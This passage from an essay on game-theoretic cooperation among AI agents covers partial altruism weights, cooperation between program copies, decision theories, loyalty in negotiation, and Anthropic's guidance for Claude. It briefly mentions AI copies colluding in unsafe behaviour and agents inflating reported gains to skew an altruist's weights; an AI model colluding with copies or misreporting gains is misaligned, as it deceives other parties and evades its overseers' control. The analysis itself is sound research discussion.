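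Practical difficulties can also justify a partial weight. Selfish partners exploit full altruists. In Xu and colleagues' Cleanup experiment, agents also learned better with α = 0.7 than with α = 1. These reasons depend on an agent's partners and learning algorithm, so a weight that suits one setting may be wrong in another.

Poor information is another possible reason for a weight below 1. Suppose the errors in an agent's estimates of other people's gains vary as much as the true gains do, and both average zero. The best simple correction is to halve each estimate. A full altruist that does this behaves as if it had α = 0.5 and trusted its raw estimates. But it still values other people's gains fully, and its behaviour should move towards α = 1 as its information improves.

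### When the other player is a copy

Two copies of a deterministic program that receive the same information must make the same choice. In the running dilemma, they can't reach the outcomes in which one gets 5 points and the other 0, so they get 3 each if they cooperate or 1 each if they defect. A selfish agent that reasons this way cooperates. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality" in 1983 and applied it to people who reason alike. Bharadwaj and colleagues note that the premise can be literally true of AI agents, because they can share source code.

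An agent that expects others to help it can still defect. Bharadwaj and colleagues compare Kant-Q with Friend-Q, an older algorithm that assumes the other agents will do whatever suits the learner best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the learner does best when it defects and the other agent cooperates, so Friend-Q agents all defect. Copies have a reason to cooperate because they can't end up with unequal outcomes.

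The argument doesn't depend on goodwill either. In *One David Lewis defects on another*, the pseudonymous writer transhumanist_atom_understander (2026) imagines two identical robots that work for rival gangs. Each would accept an extra month in prison to have the other imprisoned for a year. The writer still thinks they should cooperate, because if one had defected, the other would have too.

Two decision theories support this conclusion. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what the agent should expect given that it takes that action. If the partner makes the same choice with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q. Cooperation is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%, so the partner doesn't have to be an exact copy.

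Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory, which treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. An agent and its exact copy compute the same function, so the agent chooses the output that would be best if both produced it.

Causal decision theorists disagree because they evaluate an action by what it causes. One prisoner's choice has no effect on the other's, and defecting leads to a shorter sentence whatever the other does. The philosopher David Lewis accepted that defection is rational even against a replica. In the gang example, a robot that reasons like Lewis would conclude that its rival would have defected anyway, so cooperating would only have lengthened its own sentence. Two such robots do worse than two cooperators, but a causal theorist can reply that each faced a defector and chose the better option.

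To evaluate an option it will not take, an agent using functional decision theory must consider what would follow if a program returned an answer it provably does not return. jessicata (2026) argues in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* that this question is not well posed and that the theory therefore can't be fully formalised. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe finding the right dependencies as perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

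The designer of the copies can avoid much of this dispute, because writing the program before copying it causes all the copies to behave as they do. Each copy gets 3 points if the designer installs cooperation and 1 if the designer installs defection, so a designer who accepts causal decision theory should install cooperation. The dispute returns if the agents can reconsider, since a selfish agent that reasons causally would want to defect once it faced its copy. The designer would therefore have to make the rule binding.

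Few real agents are exact copies in the same position. Two agents may share a model but have different users, instructions or roles. Rewording the instructions changed how GPT-4o treated defectors, so agents that share a model won't necessarily make the same choices.

### When only some opponents are copies

Suppose a developer wants the best average payoff for its own users and must give all its agents one strategy, x. A fraction p of each agent's partners are copies, the rest play y, and the agents can't tell them apart. The average user then gets

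(1 − p)·π(x, y) + p·π(x, x).

This is the *homo moralis* objective with κ = p. It has the same form as a newcomer's payoff in the evolutionary model, but here the designer has a direct reason to maximise it. For symmetric games, this is the best argument for a particular partial weight, and it doesn't depend on selection, moral concern or a disputed decision theory.

In the running dilemma, suppose 40% of partners are copies and the rest always defect. Cooperation gives the average user 1.2 points, while defection gives 1. If only 20% are copies, cooperation gives 0.6, so the developer should choose defection. If the other partners always cooperate, at least half of partners must be copies before cooperation is the better policy.

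The right κ therefore rises with the developer's market share. That makes sense as a way to serve its users but is odd as a moral principle, because a small developer's agents would owe other people less than a large developer's would. The argument also gives no weight to the users of other agents. A developer that cared about them as much as its own users would maximise everyone's total payoff.

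An agent that can recognise its copies doesn't need a partial weight, because it can cooperate with them and defect against everyone else. With 40% copies and 60% defectors, its user averages 1.8 points, compared with 1.2 if it cooperated with everyone. *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) describes a program that could do this by reading its opponent's code. The program searches simultaneously for a proof that the opponent cooperates and a proof that the opponent defects. The proof that the opponent defects must come before any proof that the program itself defects. The program cooperates with its own copy and defects against a program that always defects. It also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn it 5 points.

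### Whose payoffs count?

The formula for partial altruism adds up the payoffs of "the others" but doesn't specify who they are. They could be the other agents, the people those agents act for, or everyone the interaction affects.

Counting agents can give some people too much influence. Suppose ten agents share a computing budget, and nine work for one company and one for a student. An altruist that counts every agent equally gives the company nine times the student's weight, and the company could gain more weight by splitting its work among more agents. An agent's reward can also differ from its user's interests. A sales agent, for instance, may earn its reward by closing a deal that its user later regrets. Counting people instead avoids both problems, but the altruist then has to find out who is behind each agent and what they want.

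If sellers care about each other but not about buyers, they can harm buyers, as in the pricing market. But if an agent also gives weight to outsiders, their combined interests can outweigh the user's. With α = 0.1 for each person, an agent would spend $50 of its user's money to give 1,000 strangers $1 each, because it values their gains at $100. The designer therefore has to jointly choose the weight per person and the number of people it covers.

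Universalization avoids this sum but can ignore outsiders altogether if, like the buyers in the pricing market, they have no comparable action to take.

### Putting payoffs on one scale

An altruist has to compare its own payoff with other players' payoffs. If another player's payoffs are recorded in cents instead of dollars, an altruist that doesn't convert them gives that player 100 times the intended weight. A moralist in a symmetric game avoids this problem because both parts of its objective concern its own payoff, so multiplying all its payoffs by 100 changes none of its choices.

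The moralist loses this advantage when the players have different roles. If it universalizes a plan for both buyer and seller, it has to average a buyer's payoff with a seller's, and these may go to different people with different needs. Grillo's equal-gains rule also requires comparing payoffs between people. Grillo points out that different utility functions can represent the same preferences, so a rule based on payoffs may give different results depending on which function the designer uses.

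Money is a convenient scale, but it treats an extra $100 as equally valuable to a rich person and a poor one. A designer could instead score each person's worst outcome as 0 and their best as 1. Someone who could gain $10 then has the same influence as someone who could gain $10,000. Either scale reflects a judgement about whose gains matter more.

Other agents may also exploit the scale. If an altruistic agent relies on the gains that others report, another agent can double the weight given to its user's interests by doubling the gain it reports.

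### Universalizing an action or a policy

A moralist also needs a rule for deciding when two agents are acting alike. Grillo represents this rule as a list of strategy combinations that count as alike. If one agent has three options and another has two, no list can match every option with exactly one counterpart. Grillo also discusses a proposal by Enrico Salonia, in which people act alike if they make equal sacrifices, measured from the most each could have obtained. Salonia calculates each person's sacrifice with the others' strategies held fixed, so the sacrifices may no longer be equal when everybody acts at once. Salonia's rule therefore guarantees neither an efficient outcome nor a gain for everyone.

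Universalizing a policy instead of a single action lets an agent respond to its partner, for example by playing tit-for-tat. A fully Kantian agent is indifferent between tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation, because the two do equally well if everyone follows them. An agent with κ below 1 also considers its actual payoff, so it prefers tit-for-tat, which protects it against defectors.

The same freedom can justify exploitation. For example, an agent might follow the policy "cooperate with partners who would retaliate, and defect on those who never would". If everyone followed it, everyone would be willing to retaliate, so all would cooperate and get 3 points per round. Against a partner known to cooperate unconditionally, the agent would defect and get 5. Any agent with κ below 1 therefore prefers this policy to unconditional cooperation, even though an agent that universalized single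 actions would cooperate with that partner once κ reached 1/2. Philosophers have long made a similar objection to Kant, that a sufficiently specific principle can pass the test of universal law. The designer has to decide which facts about a partner a policy may take into account, because universalization alone does not determine them.

### Loyalty, contracts and mediation

A user who appoints an agent normally expects it to take their side. Suppose a landlord wants a lease clause that would save the landlord $100 and cost the tenant $40. If the tenant's agent has α = 0.5, it values the landlord's saving at $50 and accepts the clause without asking for compensation. A loyal agent would ask for a rent reduction of more than $40, and the landlord would agree to anything below $100. With a reduction of $70, each side gains $30. The total gain is $60 in both cases, but the tenant loses $40 with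 the altruistic agent and gains $30 with the loyal one.

This is a strong argument for leaving agents loyal and helping them make deals. Contracts greatly raised selfish models' scores in Tewolde and colleagues' tests. Dafoe and colleagues (2020) and Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) likewise treat cooperation between AI systems as a problem that involves the commitments agents can make and the institutions around them, as well as the choice of kinder objectives.

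A mediator can help even when the parties can't pay each other. Suppose each player in the running dilemma may hand its move to a mediator, a program with published rules. If both players do, the program cooperates for both. If only one does, the program defects for that player. When the other player uses the mediator, a player gets 3 by using it too and at most 1 by choosing for itself. When the other player doesn't, using the mediator gives the same result as defecting, which is the best reply. Selfish agents therefore lose nothing by using the mediator, though they have to trust the program to follow its rules.

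Nobody will write a contract about a can on the beach, and no contract foresees every situation. A contract may also benefit its parties and harm other people, as when two sellers agree to keep prices high. Laws can protect outsiders from some of these agreements. An agent's own objective matters most where neither a contract nor a law applies.

A user can also authorise an agent to make concessions. A tenant who wants to stay on good terms with the landlord may be happy to give up the $40, and an agent that concedes it with the tenant's approval is still acting for the tenant. A developer who built in the same generosity without telling anyone would be giving away the tenant's money.

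### What Anthropic asks of Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models, distinguishes Claude's "principals", whose instructions Claude acts on, from everybody else. In a negotiation, Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party, and to keep caring about the wellbeing of the people on that side, but "without representing their interests". Claude should be courteous to other AI agents if they are courteous too, and may treat hostile ones with suspicion.

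These instructions ask for loyalty within limits. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. For decisions about possible harm, it lists values for Claude to weigh, including autonomy, privacy and animal welfare, in no particular order and without numerical weights. It also asks Claude not to adopt a fixed ethical framework, so a fixed α or κ would fit poorly.

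Anthropic's guidance for Claude includes a method that resembles universalization. Anthropic describes Claude's responses as "more like policies than individual choices", because many people send similar messages. It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and ask which response would be best for all of them. For example, Claude should probably explain which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, since most people who ask are curious or want to stay safe. But it should refuse some very dangerous requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

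Under the economists' Kantian rule, *Homo moralis* considers what it would gain if other players acted as it does, whereas in this exercise Claude considers how one response would affect everyone who might receive it. The repetition is largely real, because copies of the same model answer many similar messages. The reasoning is therefore closer to the argument for designing a policy for copies, except that the policy should serve users and the public, not the copies' own payoffs.

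Another passage concerns illegitimate seizures of power, which have traditionally needed the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and citizens. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of these "many hands" and to refuse to help. One soldier's refusal may achieve little, but a coup can fail if enough soldiers refuse, so the reasoning resembles Laffont's beach example. However, Anthropic justifies the refusal by the need to preserve a check on power, not by what Claude would gain if everyone refused.

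Anthropic also treats the existence of copies as a source of risk. It asks Claude not to collude with other AIs or copies of itself in unsafe behaviour, and warns that Claude's mistakes may repeat across many conversations. In *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, thezvi notes that the constitution doesn't explicitly discuss functional decision theory. The web version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says that some specialised models don't fully fit the document, and that Claude's behaviour may not always match its ideals.
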